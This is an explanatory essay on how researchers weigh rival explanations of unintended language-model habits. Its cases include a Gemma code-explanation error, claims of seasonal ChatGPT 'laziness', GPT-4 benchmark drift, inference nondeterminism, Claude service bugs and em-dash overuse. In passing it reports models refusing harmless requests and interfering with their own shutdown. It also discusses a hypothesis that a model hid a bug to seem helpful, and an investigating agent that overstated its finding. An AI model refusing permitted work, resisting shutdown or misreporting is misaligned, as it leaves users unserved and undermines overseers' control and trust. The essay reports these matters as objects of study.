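# How researchers decide between rival explanations of odd behavior in language models

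## What counts as an explanation of odd behavior?

A language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore produce a different reply each time, so measuring how often a model does something requires sampling many replies and counting.

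Developers make a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe or a forum argument but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. According to Goedecke's *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, companies in the era of OpenAI's GPT-4o paid hundreds of people to talk with the model and grade its outputs, then used the grades in further training.

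A trained model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, while its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, differ from one prompt to the next. Researchers can record and alter activations, but they are unlabeled, and working out what they represent is a research field of its own.

Language models have habits that nobody intended. They overuse the em dash, flatter users, refuse harmless requests and, in some experiments, interfere with their own shutdown. Each habit has several plausible explanations, and researchers disagree about them partly because they mean different things by "why".

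### Four questions inside one "why"

If a chatbot answers an English question in French, one person might explain it by pointing to the French surname in the user's signature. Another might point to activations that represent "French speaker" and raise the probability of French words. A third might blame training conversations in which people with French names got French replies, and a fourth might say the model was trying to please the user. All four could be right, because they are answering different questions.

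The trigger question is which feature of the prompt set the behavior off. Researchers investigate it with a counterfactual edit, changing one feature of the prompt or environment to see whether the behavior changes. The computation question is what happened inside the model between prompt and reply. The training question is what in the model's history made it respond this way. The aim question is what outcome, if any, the model was working toward.

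Three of these explanations correspond to established lines of research. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe methods that score how much each input feature, training example or internal component influenced a single output. They argue that the three kinds of method share their basic techniques. The simplest is removal, in which researchers blank out part of the input, retrain the model without one document, or disturb a component, and then measure how much the output changes. Testing an edited prompt takes one more run of the model, but strictly removing a training document takes a new training run for every document tested, so researchers mostly approximate it. Removing things one at a time may also miss effects that two features produce only in combination.

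That scheme doesn't cover whether the behavior has an aim. One workable test is to block one way of reaching the suspected result. If the model was working toward that result, it should become more likely to use other ways of reaching it. Many habits, such as frequent use of a punctuation mark, may have no aim in this sense.

The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen separated questions about an animal behavior's mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) adapted these questions to machines. In that paper, a behavior's function is what it does for the people and companies around the machine, not an aim of the model, and it helps explain why machines with that behavior become common. For example, a social media algorithm that maximizes engagement may spread because sites that use it outlast their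 competitors, regardless of what the algorithm itself computes.

The standard example is that male birds sing in spring to attract mates, and also because their testosterone rises. MacDougall-Shackleton (2011), in *The levels of analysis revisited*, points out that both statements could be true or both false, and that proving one does not refute the other, because they answer different questions. He also warns that even answers to the same question need not exclude each other, which people tend to forget. For example, when a songbird hears song, a certain gene becomes more active in the hearing regions of its brain. One hypothesis links this to stored memories of song, and another links it to attention. Both hypotheses concern mechanism, and both could be correct. So only answers to the same question can compete, and researchers need to check case by case whether they do.

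The questions are also related. Taborsky (2014) calls Tinbergen's separation of them a logical error, arguing that nobody can understand how a behavior develops without considering what causes it and what it is good for. This objection has some force for language models, although the questions remain distinct. Training must have produced weights that can carry out the computation, so a finding about the computation can make one explanation of what happened in training less likely.

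Most proposed explanations for habits of style fall into three groups, which Goedecke distinguishes in discussing the em dash. The first is that something about generating text one token at a time favors a certain mark or word. The second is that the people grading the model's answers liked the habit or wrote that way themselves. The third is that the training data was already full of the habit. The first explanation mainly concerns how the model computes its output, while the other two concern how training produced the habit. The feedback and data explanations can both be true if the pretraining text supplied the habit at a low rate and the graders then rewarded it. Goedecke favors the data explanation but admits that his case is largely speculative.

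### When the evidence fits several theories

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits several explanations equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Causal explanations can be underdetermined in the same way. A correlation between playing violent video games and being aggressive in the playground could arise because the games make children aggressive, because aggressive children seek out such games, or because something else, such as bullying, causes both.

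This kind of underdetermination is often temporary. Later evidence can separate theories that present evidence cannot, and Bayes' rule gives a way to tell which evidence will do so. For two rival theories A and B, the rule takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

The prior odds are how much more probable A seemed than B before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison after it. P(evidence | A) is the probability of seeing that evidence if A is true. The formula comes from writing Bayes' rule once for each theory and dividing one equation by the other. The overall probability of the evidence appears in both and cancels, so researchers don't have to estimate it, which would be very hard.

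Suppose a chatbot opens most of its replies with "Certainly". Theory A is that human graders rewarded the word, and theory B is that the model picked it up from the pretraining text. An investigator initially thinks B is twice as likely, so the prior odds of A over B are 0.5. She then collects ten thousand replies and finds that 70% of them open with "Certainly". Both theories were proposed to explain that habit, so the finding has a high probability under each, say 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the odds stay at 0.5 even if she collects another ten thousand replies of the same sort.

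She then tries the base model, which was pretrained but received no feedback, and it hardly ever opens an answer with "Certainly". Suppose that result has a probability of 0.8 if the graders created the habit (A) and 0.1 if the pretraining text did (B). The result is 8 times as likely under A, so the odds of A over B rise from 0.5 to 0.5 × 8 = 4. If A and B are the only candidates, A now has a probability of 80%.

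That "if" matters because developers often write sample conversations by hand and train on them before any grading begins, and those samples could have contained the word too. This third theory predicts the base-model result as well as A does, so the ratio between those two is again 1 and the experiment can't distinguish them. If A and B could both be true, "both" belongs on the list as a separate theory with its own predictions. The 0.8 and the 0.1 are judgments, and another investigator might put them closer together, but the arithmetic shows which number the two investigators disagree about.

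In the extreme case, a theory gives the observed result a probability near zero, and the result all but eliminates the theory. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other sciences because their researchers routinely sought such eliminations. His method is to devise alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat with the hypotheses that survive. "Any conclusion that is not an exclusion is insecure", he wrote. One of his examples is benzene, which should have five varieties of a certain kind of derivative if the bonds in its ring alternate and three if the bonds are all equivalent. Chemists found three, which excluded alternating bonds.

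Platt also suggested asking anyone with a theory what experiment could disprove it. He tells of a chemistry professor who explains to his class why one bond is longer than another. A student points out that the table shows the first bond is shorter, and the professor explains that just as easily. If a theory could explain either result, then observing one of them is not evidence for the theory.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already described a limit on this program. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with assumptions about instruments and background conditions, so a failed prediction does not reveal whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on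 Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they supposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Newton's theory was wrong. In experiments on language models, the background assumptions are more mundane. Researchers assume that an edit changed only what they meant to change and that their count captured the behavior in question, and these assumptions fail often enough to need checking.

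### A worked case: the randomNum error

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small error found with CHIVE, an automated pipeline for finding unexpected replies and testing explanations of them. A user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum, which takes two parameters, max and min. It multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies.

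One explanation is that the model cannot do the arithmetic. Another is that the parameter names mislead it, since a parameter called max looks like an upper limit but isn't one in this function. A counterfactual edit that renames the parameters to a and b, and changes nothing else, can test between the two. The arithmetic is as hard as before, so a model that cannot do it should keep failing. After the renaming, Gemma misstated the range in 1 of 30 replies. If the true error rate had stayed at 26 in 30, the chance of seeing at most one error would be about 1 in 10²⁴, so the result excludes the arithmetic explanation in Platt's sense.

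The investigation went on to further edits, each again measured over 30 replies.

| Version of the prompt | Replies with the error |
|---|---|
| Original names, max and min | 87% |
| Renamed a and b | 3% |
| Renamed multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Only max renamed (to a) | 17% |
| Only min renamed (to offset) | 7% |
| Renamed range and offset | 20% |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
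| Comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Model asked to find bugs | 43% |

The names upper and lower, which also suggest limits, trigger the error too, though less often, so the exact words max and min are not required. Changing either name alone nearly removes the error, so the trigger is the combination of the two. A test that changed only one name at a time would have attributed almost the whole effect to each. The surrounding script does not seem to matter, since 93% and 87% differ by only two replies.

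Another model graded each reply with a fixed yes-or-no question, which grouped replies that gave no range with correct ones. The 1 in 30 therefore shows that the false statement nearly vanished, but does not by itself show that the other 29 replies got the range right.

With that reservation, the experiments answer the trigger question for this model and this piece of code, but they provide weaker evidence on the aim question. One rival account held that the model saw the mismatch between names and arithmetic and kept quiet about the bug in order to seem helpful. Renaming the parameters to a and b cannot test this account, because it removes the mismatch. Both theories then predict that the error will disappear, so the ratio between them is close to 1. Another edit, which asked the model to find bugs, was meant to separate them. The error persisted in 43% of replies, so the investigating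 agent, itself a language model, marked the account "refuted". That verdict is too strong, because the error rate had fallen by half. The edit also has a confound, which is something else that changes along with the suspected cause and could produce the same result. A request to look for bugs may lead a model to check the arithmetic more carefully, whatever it was aiming at before. The rival account remains unlikely, mainly because it seemed unlikely before the experiments.

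The agent only changed prompts and counted replies, so there is no evidence here about the model's internal computation. Its written report can give a different impression, because it attributes the error to a "semantic prior" that overrides the model's own reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behavior that prompt edits can test, and they expressly exclude internal computation and training data. They treat only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because many of the written explanations are probably wrong in part.

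It is also an open question what in training led to the behavior. Existing code is a plausible source, since programmers write many functions that take a min and a max and return a number between them, and a model that had learned from thousands of these might well expect another. But the renaming experiment would have come out the same if the model had learned the association from ordinary English, where a maximum is the most something can be, or from coding exercises in post-training. To distinguish these sources, researchers would have to compare Gemma with its base model, search the training data, or train a model without such functions and show it the script.

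## Is the oddity in the model, or in how it was run and measured?

A chatbot's replies depend on more than the model's weights. The company's servers run the weights, its software picks each token from the probabilities, and the product adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. A fault in any of these can change the replies while the weights stay the same, and a badly built test can make an unchanged model look changed. These possibilities are worth checking before explanations based on what the model has learned or wants, because they usually take less work to test.

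### The winter theory

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, some said it was refusing to complete tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said the change was not intentional. A popular theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. ChatGPT's system prompt included the date, so the model could tell what month it was.

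In a note that Simon Willison republished, the developer Rob Lynch used a counterfactual edit to test whether the date in the system prompt affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's replies. He gave the model the same programming task with a date in May and with a date in December, and collected 477 replies for each. The mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of 5%. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the date had no effect, was less than one in four million.

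BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a later, failed replication that used 80 replies per month and gave a p-value of about 0.089. That is above 0.05, the customary limit for calling a result significant, but it doesn't show that the effect was never there.

The sample was too small to support that conclusion, because a failed replication is strong evidence against an effect only if it would very likely have detected that effect. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of replies. Lynch's figures imply that with 80 replies per month, the two averages had to differ by about 4.6% to be statistically significant. The replication therefore had roughly a four in ten chance of missing a true difference of 5%, about the size of Lynch's. With about 190 replies per month, the chance of detecting it would have been nine in ten. If the December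 replies were again the shorter ones, a p-value of 0.089 is about four times as probable under Lynch's effect as under no effect.

None of this establishes the winter theory, which claims more than Lynch's result shows. His p-value all but rules out chance variation among replies, but all 954 replies answered one task, and he compared only two months. Changing any word in a system prompt may shift the average length a little. A better test would use many tasks and all twelve months. Reply lengths should follow the seasons, perhaps with a dip in August as well, if the model picked up human work habits, but should show no seasonal pattern if any change of wording affects length. Even a real date effect would explain little of what users were complaining about, because they reported unfinished tasks and the replies were only 5% shorter.

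Chance results can also spread because people share the significant ones. Suppose twenty people each test a different false theory about ChatGPT and count any p-value below 0.05 as significant. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a significant result, and that is the one people will share. Lynch's p-value was far too small to have arisen this way, but many viral findings about chatbots rest on much weaker evidence.

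### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A few months earlier, a more formal study had seemed to confirm that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March and June of that year. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the results first published in July, the March version classified 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly and the June version 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

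The June version of GPT-4 scored 2.4% when asked whether numbers were prime, which should have been a warning, since random guessing would get about half right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of those prime too, while the June version called almost everything composite. The model's default guess had changed from "prime" to "composite", and neither version was good at telling the two apart.

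Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every composite with a factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by checking only the last digit. Chen and colleagues instead drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A program that rejected those and called everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test. The March version scored the same, so its score is no evidence that the model could do anything harder than check the last digit.

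The teams also interpret the same transcript differently. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed the primes up to 139, stated that none of them divides it, and correctly answered yes. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model never did the divisions.

A language model's capabilities are what it can do under some prompt, while its behavior is what it does under the prompt it gets. Most capabilities come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often, but developers regularly adjust behavior with further training. A drop in a test score may therefore mean only that the old prompt no longer brings out an ability the model still has.

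The data collected by Chen and colleagues allow a partial check of this. They noticed that the June version had stopped writing out its reasoning, even when the prompt told it to think step by step. Its average reply to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. They also asked both versions to answer without reasoning, and repeated the comparison on a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

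| Task and version of GPT-4 | Asked for the answer only | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| Primes, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| Happy numbers, June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

When neither version wrote out its reasoning, the June version did slightly better than the March version on happy numbers and somewhat worse on primes. The large gaps appear only where one version reasoned in writing and the other did not. GPT-4 had therefore changed between March and June, mainly in that it had stopped following the instruction to reason in writing. Testing whether the June version could still solve the problems would have required another way of getting it to write out its steps.

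The study's programming test had a simpler flaw. It counted a reply as a failure if the full text would not run as a program. The June version had begun to add text around its code, and those replies failed even when the code was correct.

Many users took the study as proof of a rumor that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save computing costs. OpenAI denied the rumor, and Zaharia said he and his coauthors were not suggesting it. GPT-4 might still have had the ability it seemed to have lost, but that was little help to users whose prompts had stopped working.

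### Different answers at temperature zero

The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply every time. Often it doesn't, and researchers could easily attribute the variation to a hidden change of state in the model.

Engineers had a more sober theory, which begins with rounding. Computers store most non-whole numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total:

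(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the sum of 0.1 and 10²⁰ needs more digits than the computer keeps, so the computer rounds away the 0.1 before subtracting. The second line subtracts first and loses nothing. Running a language model requires an enormous number of additions, which graphics processors divide among many cores working in parallel. According to the usual theory, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the processor adds their results in that order, so the rounding differs from run to run.

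Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, tested whether parallel processing and rounding are enough to make a graphics processor's results vary. Using both, the processor multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times and gave exactly the same answer every time. The software that runs language models almost always adds results in a fixed order, because its developers have found ways to do this with little loss of speed.

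The order changes for another reason. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and to stay fast, the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. One user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server at that moment, although none of their text gets into the reply. An identical batch would give identical results, but users can't control what else is in the batch.

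To check this, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common one 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". The team then replaced the parts of the software that added numbers in an order that depended on batch size, and when they ran the test again, all 1,000 replies were the same.

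The replacement software still worked in parallel and rounded its numbers. If the unpredictable timing of the cores had been the cause, the replies should have kept varying, so the experiment is strong evidence against the usual theory, though not against its account of rounding. The fix slows the server down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimization.

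Rounding changes the probabilities only slightly, but that can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The model then computes every later token from a different text, and the replies diverge. An investigator who compares one reply from before an edit with one from after it can mistake this divergence for an effect of the edit, so temperature zero is no substitute for sampling many replies.

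### Was Anthropic making Claude worse on purpose?

Batch size changes replies, but there is no obvious reason it should make them worse. Many users still suspect that companies quietly lower quality when their servers are busy. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, looked for such a pattern by giving one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They averaged each set of ten scores and attribute about 20% of the variance in those averages to daily and weekly rhythms. They cautiously mention server load as a possible cause.

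The study's own figures make the rhythms doubtful. Individual scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.260. Even if the model's performance never changed, averages of ten such scores would vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.260 / √10, or about 0.082. The averages' observed standard deviation was 0.083, which leaves almost no variation for the time of day to explain. The analysis also tested nearly 90 possible rhythms separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Six passed, when four or five would be expected to by luck. Even in pure noise, the tallest peaks together always account for some of the variance.

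Users of Anthropic's model Claude had better grounds for complaint in August and September 2025, when many reported that its answers had gotten worse. Some suspected the company of degrading them deliberately to save computing power. Anthropic had faced similar complaints in 2024, when Jason Clinton, who worked there, replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen", he wrote in a comment that Willison reproduced.

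In 2025 there turned out to be several such places. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time:

- From August 5, the company's routing system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers, it reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their later messages tended to follow it there.
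- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English replies.
- Around the same date, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. When the software narrowed the choice to the most probable tokens, it sometimes dropped the most probable one of all. An earlier workaround had been hiding the fault, and engineers had removed it because they believed the underlying problem was solved.

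Anthropic denied ever reducing quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The denial alone is weak evidence, since the company would probably have issued it whether or not it was true, but the details of the faults are harder to reconcile with deliberate rationing. Producing stray Thai characters saves no computing power. The routing error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests made to Claude through Google's cloud service. The faults also began with particular software changes. Only Anthropic can see its logs, so outsiders have to take the company's word for the dates and percentages.

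The users were right that quality had dropped, and Anthropic's own tests had missed it. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the benchmark scores hardly moved. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Three bugs caused different symptoms on different machines, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. In its incident notice that September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the first two bugs.

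A similar dispute in the spring of 2026 ended less clearly. Users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become forgetful and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problems to three changes to the product. On March 4, the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons from high to medium. On March 26, it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the feature keep clearing the reasoning at every turn, so the model worked without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, the company added a system prompt instruction limiting the text between actions to 25 words.

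The harmful instruction in the system prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the harm only when they deleted lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. The deletions revealed it because one of those tests was sensitive enough to show a 3% drop.

This time a theory of deliberate degradation was partly right. Anthropic chose to lower the default effort, and its own tests had shown that this somewhat reduced intelligence. The motive is still disputed. Before the company published its findings, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had attributed the change to complaints that Claude was using too many tokens. Anthropic's later account emphasized long waits. Many users believed that the company was short of computing power, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong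 decline*, quotes it conceding that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. Less reasoning shortens waits, uses fewer tokens and lowers computing costs, so the lower setting fits all of these motives equally well. Only records of how the company made the decision could show which motive was behind it.

Outsiders could have found out whether the model itself had got worse by comparing Claude Code with Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to send requests directly to the model. Anthropic said that none of the three changes affected the API. Running the same tasks many times through both, at the same effort setting, would have shown worse results in Claude Code if the fault lay in that product, and no difference if the model's weights had got worse.

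## Do models overuse the em dash to keep their options open?

Faults in servers and products are unlikely to explain why chatbots overuse the em dash (—), the long dash that joins clauses or sets off an aside. Chatbots from several companies have done it, through several generations of models. The habit also appeared suddenly. According to Goedecke, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, did not have it, GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes, and GPT-4.1 used even more. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, a 2025 survey, cites 2023 research that found fewer dashes in AI-generated text than in human text, which fits his account of the early models.

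### Token-level hedging

Token-level hedging is the theory that models favor tokens that fit many possible continuations. In *The Optionality Trap*, Lamba applies it to the em dash. A model has to write a punctuation mark before the words that follow, and it cannot change the mark afterward. Readers expect an explanation after a colon and a parallel statement after a semicolon, but almost anything can follow an em dash, including a full clause, a fragment, an aside or a correction. On this theory, a model that has not settled what comes next will keep picking the mark that is "rarely wrong", whereas a human editor looks for the best one.

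Others had suggested something similar, but Lamba considered it a hunch until someone could say what would count against it. He predicts that the excess of dashes over human use should be largest where the continuation is most open. A list almost certainly follows "The policy has three components", but after "The policy has been debated for years" the writer might elaborate, qualify the point or change direction, so the extra dashes should appear there. If they don't, he writes, the theory is wrong. He calls it "a theory, not yet a tested claim", and nobody seems to have published a test since.

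Lamba also expects dashes to cluster, because a dash in a model's earlier text makes another more likely. There is some evidence that models copy their own punctuation. Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 puts spaces around its em dashes in some replies and not in others, but usually keeps to one style within a reply. Such copying would produce clusters whatever caused the first dash, so clusters are not specific evidence for hedging.

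If the theory is right, models writing in other languages should also overuse whichever punctuation mark or connecting word is most flexible in that language. Lamba points out that comma patterns already help to identify AI-generated Korean. But this supports his theory only if the unusual commas fall mainly where the text could continue in several ways.

### When would flexibility add dashes?

The probability that a writer uses a particular mark at a given point is a sum over everything that might come next:

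P(mark) = Σ P(continuation) × P(mark | continuation)

Suppose a clause has three equally likely continuations: an explanation, a parallel statement and an aside. Writers introduce these with a colon, a semicolon and a comma, respectively, 60% of the time, and with a dash the other 40%. The dash then has a probability of 3 × 1/3 × 0.4 = 40%, while each of the other marks has 1/3 × 0.6 = 20%. The dash is the most likely mark overall, even though it is less common than the usual mark for each continuation.

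A model would write only dashes here if it always picked the most likely mark, but if it sampled from these probabilities, it would write a dash 40% of the time, as often as people do. The human figures already reflect how flexible the dash is, and pretraining teaches a model to match them, so flexibility alone does not produce overuse. Goedecke reached a similar view less formally. He doubts that "playing it safe" describes how models generate text, and notes that other marks are flexible too.

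The hedging explanation requires something that sharpens the distribution, making the most likely tokens even more likely. A low temperature setting does this. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities, which turns the dash's 0.4 into 0.16 and the 0.2 of each of the three alternatives into 0.04. After rescaling, the dash's share rises to 0.16 / 0.28, or 57%. Post-training can also sharpen the distribution, because rewarding some answers over others concentrates probability on them.

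Sharpening has the opposite effect when the kind of continuation is already settled. If only an explanation can follow, the colon has a 60% probability and the dash 40%, so sharpening makes the colon even more likely.

| Temperature | Dashes where three continuations are equally likely | Dashes where only one continuation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
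| 0 | 100% | 0% |

If a text had equal numbers of open and settled places, a temperature of 0.5 would raise its overall dash rate only from 40% to 44%, because sharpening would mostly move dashes from settled places to open ones. Total counts are therefore a poor test of hedging, yet they make up nearly all the published evidence on em dashes.

Counting dashes by place would be a much better test. A place is open if a model's possible continuations vary widely there, and settled if they vary little. Suppose that human graders liked dashes and that post-training tripled the odds of a dash everywhere. A 40% dash rate would then rise to 67% in both kinds of place, whereas hedging would put the excess in the open ones. Researchers could cut human-written sentences just before a punctuation mark, sample many continuations from a model to see how much they vary, and compare the model's probability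 of a dash with how often human writers used one at similar places. Repeating this at several temperatures, with a base model and its post-trained version, would show whether any sharpening came from the sampling or from post-training. Lamba's account also assumes that the model has not yet determined its next clause when it picks the mark, which researchers can test separately.

### How many dashes do models write?

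*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) gives the most detailed em dash counts. Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies to write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model then wrote a second set with an added instruction to use "flowing prose paragraphs only" and no markdown, a plain-text notation that marks headings with # and list items with a hyphen or asterisk. The essays totaled about 240,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only three essays per set because of a limit on requests.

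| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | The same, when told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 |
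| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whether these rates amount to overuse depends on the human writing chosen for comparison. Freeburg counted 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words in eight published essays, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. An article from McGill University gives 1.62 per 1,000 for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that resembles the text used in pretraining. Brewster (2026) found about one per 1,000 in top Substack essays before ChatGPT, and nearly five in early 2026. GPT-4.1's rate is twice the early 2026 Substack rate and far above the other averages. GPT-4o uses em dashes about 1.3 times as often as Freeburg's essayists and 2.5 times as often as the web pages.

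Counting only em dashes would also miss models that use a different dash for the same purpose. Keleher found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick wrote no em dashes but did use the shorter en dash with a space on either side, the usual British alternative.

### Did the habit come from markdown?

Freeburg proposes that the em dash is "markdown leaking into prose". Much of the well-structured text on the web comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Exchange. Various dashes separate items and sections on these sites, so a model may learn to put a dash wherever one unit of meaning ends and another begins. Post-training then raises or lowers how often the model uses em dashes. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops its headings and bullet points but can keep the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash has no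 function in markdown, so the theory depends on models generalizing from other dashes to this one.

The instruction to avoid markdown removed almost all headings, lists and bold text from every model's essays, but GPT-4.1 kept 86% of its em dashes and DeepSeek V3 kept 78%. Freeburg presents this persistence as a success for the theory, but any theory that treats the em dash as ordinary punctuation predicts the same result, since an instruction to avoid markdown no more rules out dashes than commas. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Freeburg also argues that semicolons and other marks of educated prose do not persist in this way, but the experiment counted only em dashes and markdown features.

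The three Claude models lost between 84% and 98% of their em dashes, although the instruction did not mention dashes. That would make sense if these models treat the dash as a kind of formatting. But the instruction also asked for "flowing prose", which may discourage dashes by itself. Freeburg's description of the instruction in a follow-up experiment leaves that phrase out, and Claude Opus 4.6 again fell to 0.19, so the phrase is probably not the whole explanation.

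In the same follow-up, Freeburg told four models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped completely. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 11.51 to 3.86 dashes per 1,000 words, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 8.66 to 1.57. Freeburg attributes the remaining dashes to a structural impulse that overrides the instruction. The remaining dashes show that the habit was strong in those two models, but a strong habit with any other origin could have survived the instruction equally well.

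In 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1 reached 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words. Freeburg attributes this to longer texts needing more transitions, but that would increase the total number of dashes, not necessarily the rate. Lamba's idea that dashes encourage further dashes fits the higher rate better, although three essay topics are too few to support a strong conclusion.

Freeburg's most direct evidence about training comes from comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The base model wrote 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the post-trained version wrote none in 9,241 words. Freeburg concludes that pretraining on markdown creates a latent tendency to use em dashes, and that Meta's post-training suppressed this tendency while OpenAI's amplified it.

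The experiment shows that this base model sometimes uses em dashes, but not that it is unusually inclined to use them. Its rate is less than a third of the rate in OpenWebText and less than a sixth of the rate in Freeburg's human essays. Any model that had learned from text containing em dashes would produce a few, whether or not the text was in markdown. The estimate is rough because the output contained only 4 dashes, but if they occurred independently, a true rate above about 1.25 per 1,000 would be unlikely. Base models also follow requests unreliably, and the output contained 28 markdown features, so some of it may not have resembled an essay.

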